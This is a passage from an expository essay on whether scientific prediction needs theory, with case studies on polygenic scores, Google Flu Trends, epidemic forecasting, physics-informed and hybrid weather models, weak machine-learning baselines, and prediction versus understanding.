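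Even a good genetic score may add little to what doctors already know. In 2020, Joshua Elliott and colleagues tested one for coronary disease on about 350,000 British volunteers. They measured how often each method ranked someone who went on to develop the disease above someone who did not. The usual formula, which uses factors such as age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, did so 76 per cent of the time, the genetic score alone 61 per cent, and the two together 78 per cent.

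Polygenic scores are less accurate in populations other than the one they were derived from. In 2019 Alicia Martin and colleagues compared scores for 17 traits, all derived from people of European ancestry. On average the scores were less accurate by 37 per cent in people of South Asian ancestry, 50 per cent in people of East Asian ancestry and 78 per cent in people of African ancestry. Yengo's score for height accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of the variation outside European populations. One reason is that many variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with one that does, and this association differs between populations. About 79 per cent of participants in such studies were of European ancestry at the time. The loss of accuracy therefore comes mostly from recruitment rather than from chaos, long-range effects or the number of variables.

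The environment affects accuracy even within one population. Suppose a variant adds 2 points to a risk scale in smokers and nothing in non-smokers. In a study where half the participants smoke, its estimated effect is 1 point, which is wrong for both groups. In a country where a tenth of people smoke, the true average effect is only 0.2 points. In 2020, Hakhamanesh Mostafavi and colleagues found that among British people of similar ancestry, the accuracy of scores varied with age, sex or social circumstances, depending on the trait.

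Parents pass on their genes but also bring up their children, so a genetic score for years of schooling partly reflects the home. When researchers compare siblings, who share a home, the estimated genetic effects on schooling fall by nearly half. The home's contribution doesn't harm predictions for a similar population, but it means the score doesn't measure the effects of the genes alone.

### Google Flu Trends

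In 2008 Google began to estimate flu levels in the United States from web searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the share of doctor visits that involved flu-like illness, but one to two weeks late, while the company's estimates lagged by about a day. Google's engineers had compared 50 million common search queries with five years of CDC figures and kept the 45 that together fitted best. For the 2007–08 season, which they had left out of the fitting, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures.

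Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic in the spring of 2009, and Google then revised the system. In February 2013 *Nature* reported that its estimates were more than double the CDC's. Coveney and colleagues cite this overestimate as a warning against extrapolating beyond existing data.

David Lazer and colleagues gave a fuller diagnosis in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014). Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, so one bad season or flu scare in the news could not explain the error. They first blamed the way Google selected search queries. With 50 million queries and only 1,152 data points, many queries will match the flu curve by coincidence, and many others because they peak in winter. Google's engineers had removed some of these by hand, including searches about high-school basketball. Lazer and colleagues called the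 first version "part flu detector, part winter detector", which would explain why it missed a wave in spring.

They also blamed changes in the search engine. Google had begun to suggest related searches and to offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes would have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. Because Google was altering the searches it measured, the relation the system had learned between searches and flu no longer held.

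Lazer and colleagues made a more accurate forecast than Google's simply by projecting the CDC's own figures forward from three weeks earlier. Its average error was 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Google. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information. In 2015 Shihao Yang and colleagues introduced ARGO, a model that combines recent CDC figures with searches and re-estimates their weights every week. It was more accurate than Google's system, which Google stopped publishing that year.

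The system failed because of coincidental correlations, a missing baseline and shifting behaviour. Its makers could have found the first two problems with the data they had. None of Succi and Coveney's three obstacles was the main cause.

### Epidemic forecasts since 2020

Epidemics, unlike cells, have a widely used set of equations. The simplest version divides a population of N people into those still susceptible, S, those infected, I, and those recovered. The number of new infections per day is βSI/N, where β measures how readily people infect one another. This is a product term like those in Volterra's equations.

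The equations are less helpful than they look because β depends on behaviour. Suppose each infected person infects 1.1 others on average, and a generation of infections takes five days. After four weeks, the daily number of infections is 1.7 times as high. If each person infects 1.3 others, it is 4.3 times as high. But if people respond to a forecast of this fourfold rise by cutting their contacts by a third, the 1.3 becomes 0.87, and daily infections fall by more than half over the four weeks. The forecast would have been correct if people had not responded to it.

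Some early COVID-19 forecasts did not use the equations of transmission. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle fitted bell-shaped curves to death counts, using data from places where the first wave had already peaked, such as Wuhan. In early April 2020 it projected about 60,000 American deaths by August. The count passed 60,000 before the end of April and 150,000 by early August. The curves fell about as quickly as they rose. Deaths had followed that pattern under Wuhan's strict lockdown but did not in the United States. The institute then switched to a model that included the transmission equations.

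From April 2020 the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of American teams. In 2022 Estee Cramer and colleagues compared 27 models that forecast deaths. A third of them did no better than a baseline that predicted next week's deaths would equal this week's, with a margin of error taken from past changes. The accurate models included both theory-based and statistical ones. One of the best, from the University of Massachusetts, kept the standard epidemic equations but continually re-estimated the transmission rate from recent data. An ensemble that combined all the teams' forecasts was the most consistently accurate. Errors were three to five times as large for forecasts 20 weeks ahead as for forecasts one week ahead.

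COVID-19 deaths were easier to forecast than cases because deaths follow infections by several weeks, so recent case counts give some warning. Case forecasts often failed to predict sharp rises, and the CDC stopped publishing them in December 2021.

Theory-based and statistical models had also performed similarly before the pandemic. In 2019 Nicholas Reich and colleagues compared 22 models on seven American flu seasons and found only small differences between the best of each kind.

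In FluSight, the CDC's contest to forecast hospital admissions with flu, only 6 of 23 models beat a similar baseline in 2021–22, when the pandemic had disrupted the usual seasons. In 2022–23, 12 of 18 did. Flusion, a machine-learning system with no equations of transmission, won in 2023–24. Its developers, Evan Ray and colleagues, attributed its success to training on every state at once and on two longer-running flu records as well as the short record of hospital admissions. As with the weather networks, data from elsewhere made up for a short local record.

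AI systems can now also write forecasting programs. In 2025 Eser Aygün and colleagues at Google described a system that generated 14 models for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions, some by recombining the methods of existing models. All 14 were more accurate than the CDC's ensemble in a retrospective test.

These successes are in forecasting a few weeks ahead for a disease with recent data. The FluSight ensemble was among the most accurate models in both the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons, but it too was least accurate when admissions were changing quickly, which is when hospitals most need a forecast.

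## Hybrid methods and what theory adds

The University of Massachusetts model of COVID-19 was a hybrid method, and Coveney, Succi, Hosni and Vulpiani all recommend combining data with theory in some form. But purely data-driven prediction has succeeded so often since 2019 that it is no longer obvious what theory adds. Its contribution depends a good deal on where it enters the method.

### Theory that shapes the data

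Researchers can use theory to choose which data to record. In 2012 the Large Hadron Collider at CERN produced several hundred million proton collisions a second, and each of its two largest experiments could store only several hundred of them. The Standard Model did not predict the mass of the Higgs boson, but for every possible mass it gave the share of Higgs bosons that would decay in each way, for example into two photons. Physicists set the detectors' filters to keep collisions that contained these decay products. Coveney and colleagues want biologists to use theory to design their experiments too. However, such filters permanently discard anything that nobody thought to look for.

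Theory can also produce the training data, as when weather networks learn from a reanalysis or force fields learn from quantum-mechanical calculations. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* classes a weather network as independent of physics if it needs no physics model to make its forecasts. Those forecasts still depend on the physics behind the training data, because the network will learn any simulation errors that observations have not corrected.

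### Theory in the loss function

A neural network's training loss usually measures only how far its output is from the recorded values. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, added a second term that measures how badly the output violates a known equation. They called the result a physics-informed neural network.

In the case of Volterra's fish, a network takes a time and returns the stocks of prey and predators at that time. Suppose it returns 30 and 8 for some date. Because a network is a chain of simple functions, a program can also calculate exactly how fast its output is changing at that date. If the network's prey curve is rising by 9 units a year, while Volterra's equation gives 6 at those stocks, the mismatch of 3 adds its square, 9, to the loss. This check doesn't require a fish count from that date, so the program can repeat it at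 any number of dates.

Raissi and colleagues tried the method on Burgers' equation, a simplified equation of fluid motion in which a smooth wave steepens into something close to a shock:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) ∂²u/∂x² = 0

Here u is the velocity at position x and time t. With f for the left-hand side, calculated from the network's output, the loss is

loss = (1/N_u) Σ |u(tᵢ, xᵢ) − uᵢ|² + (1/N_f) Σ |f(tⱼ, xⱼ)|²

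The first sum runs over N_u points where the velocity is known, and the second over N_f check points where only the equation applies. Training used 100 known values, all at the starting time or at the two ends of the interval, and 10,000 check points. It took about a minute, and the network reproduced the whole solution, including the steep part, with an error of 0.07 per cent.

The error did not fall steadily as they added points, as these figures from their paper show.

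| Known values | 2,000 check points | 4,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | 44% | 120% | 4.2% |
| 80 | 0.55% | 0.10% | 0.78% | 0.45% |
| 100 | 6.6% | 27% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 200 | 15% | 0.23% | 0.09% | 0.05% |

With 4,000 check points, increasing the number of known values from 80 to 100 raised the error from 0.1 to 27 per cent. The loss is lowest at the correct solution, but training does not reliably reach it. Raissi and colleagues also warned that the number of check points could become a severe bottleneck in problems with many dimensions, an example of the curse of dimensionality.

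Since the equation and the starting values determine the solution, the network here did the job of an ordinary numerical solver. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, note that physics-informed networks are orders of magnitude slower than standard methods at solving known equations and often fail to converge even on toy problems. The method makes more sense when some of the equation is unknown. In *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (2017), the same three researchers used it to discover equations from data, adjusting the unknown constants together with the network's weights during training. Networks have had some success at such problems, though McGreivy and Hakim say they do not appear to beat older grid-based methods.

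The user must also decide how heavily to weight the equation against the data. *Modeling Batch Crystallization under Uncertainty Using Physics-informed Machine Learning* (2026) tested a network given an incorrect solubility formula, varying the weight on the physics from 0.01 to 1,000. With a heavy weight, the network followed the wrong formula and could not adapt to the data. A moderate weight still helped, and the network's forecasts were clearly better than those from solving the flawed equations directly.

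### Theory in the architecture

A penalty in the loss makes physically impossible predictions less likely, but the design of a network can rule them out. Suppose two neighbouring grid cells hold 50 and 30 units of water. A network that predicts the next amount in each cell might return 48 and 35, which adds 3 units that don't exist. If the network instead predicts only the flow between the cells, say 4 units from the first to the second, the new amounts are 46 and 34, and the total stays at 80 however wrong the predicted flow is.

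Symmetry can also be built into a network. The energy of a molecule does not change when the molecule moves or turns, and the forces on its atoms turn with it. A network whose output behaves this way is called equivariant. The positions of three atoms take nine numbers, but their energy depends only on the three distances between them. By the noiseless rate given earlier, with a smoothness of 2, halving the error takes about 23 times as many examples with nine inputs and 2.8 times as many with three. The reduction in inputs is proportionally smaller for larger molecules. A hundred atoms need 300 numbers, and removing position and orientation leaves 294, so most of the reduction has to come from locality.

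A network without built-in symmetry can learn it from randomly rotated examples, a technique called augmentation. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared this technique with equivariant networks, which have the symmetry built in, on simulated interactions between rigid bodies. The equivariant networks needed less data, although augmentation closed that gap with enough training. The equivariant networks were also more accurate at every amount of computation tested.

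*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) found a sharper difference. Networks trained on rotated copies fell short of an accuracy that the network with built-in symmetry reached. They matched it once the researchers also averaged each prediction over all orientations of the input. This averaging makes the output exactly symmetric, so the comparison shows how much exact symmetry improved accuracy in this experiment, whether it was built in or obtained by averaging.

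### A learned part inside a solver

Weather models solve the equations of motion on a grid and use rough formulas for whatever is too small for the grid, such as clouds. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, replaced those formulas with a neural network. Their model, NeuralGCM, makes a forecast as follows:

1. An encoder converts the reanalysis for the starting time into the variables and height levels that the solver uses. It includes a learned correction that removes spurious fast waves, the kind that ruined Richardson's forecast in 1922.
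2. The solver calculates how fast the wind, temperature, surface pressure and three forms of water are changing because of large-scale motion.
3. The network takes in the state of a single vertical column of air and returns the further changes due to clouds, radiation, rain and small eddies. It uses the same weights for every column on Earth.
4. The program adds the two rates and moves the state forward. If the winds are warming the air at some point by 0.3 degrees an hour and the network adds 0.2, the air there is 0.25 degrees warmer after half an hour.
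5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches the forecast time, and a decoder converts the result back. To save computing, it runs the network only about once per half-hour of weather and lets the solver take several short steps in between.

Developers of earlier hybrids trained the network separately and then inserted it into the solver, which often made the combined model unstable or caused its climate to drift. Kochkov and colleagues wrote a differentiable solver, which let them calculate how each network weight affects a forecast across hundreds of time steps. They could then train the network on the errors of whole forecasts, which they lengthened from six hours to five days during training.

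Across 732 forecasts for 2020, a year the networks had not trained on, NeuralGCM and the purely data-driven GraphCast were the most accurate over the first one to three days. An ensemble version of NeuralGCM beat ECMWF's physics ensemble for almost all variables, heights and lead times, while using a grid eight times coarser. Single forecasts from NeuralGCM were less blurred than GraphCast's but more blurred than those from ECMWF's physics model. NeuralGCM's faults include too little extreme rain in the tropics and the lack of a butterfly effect. Purely data-driven ensembles have since beaten ECMWF's physics ensemble too, so a good forecast does not require a physics solver.

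Some hybrids leave the solver as it is and add a learned model around it. *The Utility of Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Solar Power Production Forecasting* (2026) describes the two usual forms. In one, a network receives the output of a physical model of the solar panels as additional input. In the other, the network also predicts the physical model's error, and the final forecast is the physical forecast plus this predicted error. Such designs take comparatively little work if a good enough physical model exists. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of methods for predicting when batteries and machines will fail, warns that a learned model that only receives physical quantities as input is still a black box, which can give physically impossible answers and extrapolate unreliably.

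### Equations fitted from data

Methods that search a library of terms for a system's equations are also hybrids, since a person chooses the terms. A widely used version is sparse regression, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016. For the Adriatic, the researcher would list candidate terms for prey growth, such as x, y, x², xy and y². A program then fits a coefficient for each term, deletes the terms whose coefficients are close to zero, and fits the rest again. Suppose that in the peacetime records prey grow at a rate of 0.4 a year per unit of prey when there are 4 units of predators, 0 when there are 8 and −0.4 when there are 12. The program would return dx/dt = 0.8x − 0.1xy, which is Volterra's equation with fishing included.

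This example shows two limits of the method. First, it needs rates of change, and estimating them by subtracting one count from the next magnifies errors in the counts. If each count is typically off by 1 unit and the counts are a tenth of a year apart, the estimated rate is typically off by 14 units a year, more than the true rate. Second, the fitted equation would not have predicted the sharks' larger share in wartime. Its coefficient of 0.8 combines natural growth of 1 with a loss of 0.2 to the boats, and separating the two requires knowing about the boats or having records from years with different amounts of fishing, which the peacetime records don't provide.

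Hosni and Vulpiani also argue that finding the coefficients is feasible when a researcher knows the right variables and roughly what form the equations take, but far harder without that knowledge. They note that Volterra relied on an analogy and used the data mainly as a prompt.

### Data alone, theory alone and both

A 2018 experiment by Ott's group did the most to popularize hybrid methods. It combined an approximate model of the system with a reservoir computer. At each step, the model made a short forecast from the current state. Half of the reservoir's nodes received that forecast, and the other half received the current state. Linear regression found the weights that best combined the model's forecast with the nodes' activity, and the program fed the combined forecast back in as the next state.

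Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning’s ‘Amazing’ Ability to Predict Chaos* (2018) reported the comparison quoted earlier, in which the hybrid predicted the flame front for twelve Lyapunov times and the data-only method for eight. The two figures come from different experiments. The data-only study used 64 reservoirs and a ring of 512 points, while the hybrid study used one reservoir and a ring of 64 points, so the difference does not measure how much adding the model improved the prediction.

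In *Hybrid Forecasting of Chaotic Processes*, Pathak, Wikner and colleagues (2018) compared a hybrid with each of its two parts. They forecast a system governed by a known equation, and their imperfect model was the same equation with one coefficient wrong by 10 per cent. This model alone gave useful forecasts for only a fraction of a Lyapunov time, as did a small reservoir of 500 nodes. The hybrid of the two gave useful forecasts for about four Lyapunov times. By the formula for the forecast horizon, this gain is equivalent to making the initial errors more than 20 times smaller. On the Lorenz equations, a hybrid with a 50-node reservoir did about as well as a 500-node reservoir alone.

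The result is striking, but the set-up favored the hybrid because the model had the right form with only one wrong parameter, and the data had no noise. Models of real systems usually leave out parts of the system entirely.

Gilpin (2023), in *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems*, ran a much broader test of 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems with few variables. Given plenty of data, large general-purpose networks performed best, and the best methods stayed accurate for about 14 Lyapunov times on average. When data or computing power was scarce, methods designed for dynamical systems did better, particularly reservoir computers. Gilpin calls some of these methods physics-based hybrids, but they receive no equations for the system. They assume only that the data come from something that evolves under fixed laws, so the study shows that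 even very weak theory helps when data are scarce.

Recent weather studies give mixed results for hybrids. *Physics-Constrained Neural Networks for Improved Short-Term Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared purely data-driven and hybrid networks over the South Pacific. The data-driven networks were more accurate at 24 to 60 hours ahead, because the hybrids contained simplified equations whose errors accumulated, but the hybrids produced more realistic weather patterns, with sharper gradients. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review of published comparisons, found that hybrids gave some of the largest and most consistent gains on extremes. Many of the hybrids it covers simply use a learned program to correct a physics model's output after the model has run.

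### Weak baselines

Many claims that machine learning beats physics are about speed. A standard solver takes hours to solve the known equations of a fluid, while a trained network gives an answer in seconds. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles that compared machine learning with standard solvers on fluid-related equations, and 76 reported that machine learning did better. They judged the comparison unfair in 60 of those 76 (79 per cent) because the standard method was weaker than it should have been.

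They found two common faults. Some articles timed a network against a solver running at far higher accuracy than the network could reach. A solver runs faster at lower accuracy. Halving the resolution of a two-dimensional simulation leaves a quarter of the cells and usually allows half as many time steps, so the work falls to an eighth. The comparison should therefore use a solver coarse enough to be no more accurate than the network. Other articles used a slow solver when much faster ones existed for the same problem.

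McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with better solvers. In nine cases the better solver was at least a hundred times faster than the original, and in seven it beat the machine-learning method. One of the seven involved an earlier hybrid by Kochkov and colleagues, a fluid solver with a learned part that had appeared to run 40 to 80 times faster than the standard method. Hybrids were therefore no safer from this mistake than purely data-driven programs. The review left out physics-informed networks because they were already known to be slow.

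The finding applies where the equations are known and can be solved to any desired accuracy. It is much weaker evidence about weather forecasting, where even the best solvers only approximate clouds. Weather forecasts are compared with observed weather, and the physics-based baseline is an operational system that agencies have improved for decades.

### Testing the case for hybrids

Advocates of hybrid methods usually argue that theory reduces the data needed, makes extrapolation safer, guarantees that predictions obey physical laws, and provides understanding. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

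The best-supported benefit of adding theory is that models need less data. This benefit appears in Gilpin's tests with short records, in the equivariant networks and in the chaos experiment. It matters most where records are few and researchers can't produce more, as with patients. Where data are plentiful, the advantage can vanish and wrong theory can make predictions worse, as the South Pacific forecasts suggest.

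Theory improves extrapolation when it covers the new conditions so that the learned part does not have to, as with the 1/r law in the hidden-charge force fields. Kochkov and colleagues trained NeuralGCM and GraphCast on data up to 2017 and tested both on the next five years. GraphCast's errors tended to grow as the test year moved further from the training period, but NeuralGCM's did not. NeuralGCM's equations of motion would hold in a much warmer world, but its network learned about clouds from the past climate, and what it learned might not apply there. Kochkov and colleagues say in their 2024 *Nature* paper that the model does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

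A hybrid method guarantees conservation laws if its network predicts flows between cells, but not if it only adds a penalty to the loss. NeuralGCM's network can change the amount of water in a column, and Kochkov and colleagues calculate net rainfall from that change. A forecast can also obey the laws and still be wrong, since one in which nothing ever moves conserves mass, momentum and energy. Guaranteeing conservation can also reduce accuracy, as it did for the energy-conserving versions of the all-pairs molecular model AllScAIP.

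### Built-in knowledge or more computation

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known argument against building in knowledge. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, researchers kept putting human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but general methods using more computation kept overtaking them. This happened in chess, Go and speech recognition. Creed and colleagues describe the same dispute now dividing designers of force fields. Defenders of built-in knowledge, who speak of a "Bittersweet Lesson", reply that symmetries, conservation laws and locality are facts about the world, unlike a chess player's rules of thumb.

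Building facts about the world into a network can still be unnecessary if the network learns them easily. AllScAIP and GraphCast both support Sutton's argument. AllScAIP needed its built-in geometry less as it grew. GraphCast forecasts about as well as NeuralGCM for the first few days, and its code has 5,417 lines, compared with 376,578 for the atmospheric model of the US weather agency NOAA. In Brehmer and colleagues' experiments, however, equivariant networks outperformed non-equivariant ones at every compute budget. But their test problem was exactly symmetric, and a real system may be only approximately so.

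*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) objects that every learning method has built-in assumptions, because it must prefer some patterns to others to generalize from examples. It says general networks succeed because their preference for simple patterns suits most natural data. That is true, but a preference for simple patterns is not a theory of any particular system, so it does not support the claim that prediction needs one. The paper adds that strong physical assumptions reduce the data needed but risk encoding the wrong physics.

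Sutton also assumes that data and computation keep growing. Computation does, but researchers can't quickly collect another forty years of satellite records. They often simulate the data instead, as Microsoft did for its Skala functional. Scaling up then depends on theory, which is used to generate the training set rather than to design the network. Forecasting systems that learn from weather observations alone are an exception, and so far the global ones perform worse than the operational physics models.

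### Random-looking weights

Some critics might object that we learn nothing from networks, even when they predict well. Tucny and colleagues examined this objection with the rarefied gas described earlier, which obeys the Boltzmann equation. They trained a network with nine hidden layers of 100 units to predict the velocity, pressure and stresses of the gas flowing through a regular array of cylinders, given a position in the array and a Knudsen number. The training data came from a simulation that follows sample molecules, and the training penalized violations of the conservation of mass and momentum.

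After the network reproduced the flow, Tucny and colleagues looked for traces of the physics in its weights. When a solver works on a regular grid, each point directly affects only its neighbours, so the matrix that describes one step has most of its non-zero entries close to the diagonal. The network's weights had no such structure, and in the first and last of the deep layers they followed a bell curve centred on zero, like random numbers. Tucny and colleagues suggest that simulation and learning reach the same answer by separate routes, and wonder whether science may have to do without insight.

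A histogram of the weights cannot establish that they are random, because it shows their sizes but not their positions in the matrix, where any structure would lie. Tucny and colleagues answer that a product of random-looking matrices is itself effectively random, but a random rotation in 100 dimensions is a counterexample. Its entries closely follow a bell curve, and so do those of the reverse rotation, yet applying one after the other returns every input unchanged. Trained layers are fitted to work together in much the same way. If they were really random, the network could not have predicted the flow.

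There was also little reason to expect a solver's pattern in the weights. A solver's matrix acts on the values of the gas at all the grid points, whereas this network receives the coordinates of one point at a time. Its hidden units do not correspond to places in the gas, and their order within a layer is arbitrary. The statistics of two layers in one network show that physical structure need not be visible in the raw weights. Finding out whether the network contains such structure would require studying what it computes, for instance by altering parts of it and observing how the predicted flow changes.

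Such studies sometimes succeed. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 113. Its weights looked meaningless until the researchers expressed them in terms of waves, which showed that the network was adding angles with formulas from school trigonometry. Nobody has done anything comparable for a full weather model. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* gives reasons to think that some of the difficulty is permanent. A network's final weights depend sensitively on its starting weights and training data, and removing that sensitivity would change how networks learn.

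### Prediction and understanding

Sanjuán argues that prediction and understanding are separate aims and that science needs both. Ptolemy's model placed the Earth at the centre and did not include gravity, yet astronomers used it for centuries to predict the positions of the planets. Newton's laws explained the planets' motions and also made new kinds of prediction possible. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers supposed that an unknown body was pulling on it. Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws to calculate where that body must be, which a record of Uranus's past positions could not have shown on its own. Observers found Neptune there in 1846.

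Sanjuán recounts that Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers looked for another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Mercury's orbit was explained only when Einstein replaced Newton's law. The same reasoning from the same trusted theory had succeeded once and failed once, and only observation could tell the two cases apart.

It is also unclear what Newton understood that Ptolemy did not. Coveney and colleagues stress that Newton declined to say what causes gravity and offered only a mathematical rule. If that counts as understanding, understanding cannot require knowing the cause. Newton's advantage was a short rule that also applied to objects it was not derived from. As Hansen and Succi put it, one measured constant covers apples, billiard balls and the Moon. Understanding in this sense is partly the ability to predict what happens under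 new conditions.

Anderson's side can therefore argue that prediction is the only test that counts, provided the tests include unfamiliar cases. Prediction is enough for many purposes. A farmer deciding whether to harvest on Thursday needs a reliable forecast of rain, and the customers for Coveney's cement network needed only its predictions. Coveney complained that the network did not help in designing new materials, which is a different task.

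Forecasts from past records most often fall short when people use them to decide what to change. Sanjuán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argues that data alone can never answer causal questions and that one needs a model of the process that produced the data. A forecaster with peacetime catches can predict next year's shark numbers but not the effect of a fishing ban. Measuring that effect would not require a deep theory or any equations, because fishing could be banned in a few randomly chosen areas and the results compared with the rest.

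Medicine largely works this way. Regulators rely mainly on randomized trials, and the official labels of many approved drugs state that the mechanism is unknown, although Coveney and Highfield wrote in 2020 that regulators will always require a mechanistic explanation before they approve a drug. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without agreeing on how it works. A trial's results apply only to the drug, dose and kind of patient tested, and a company that wants to design a better drug than lithium has very little guidance.
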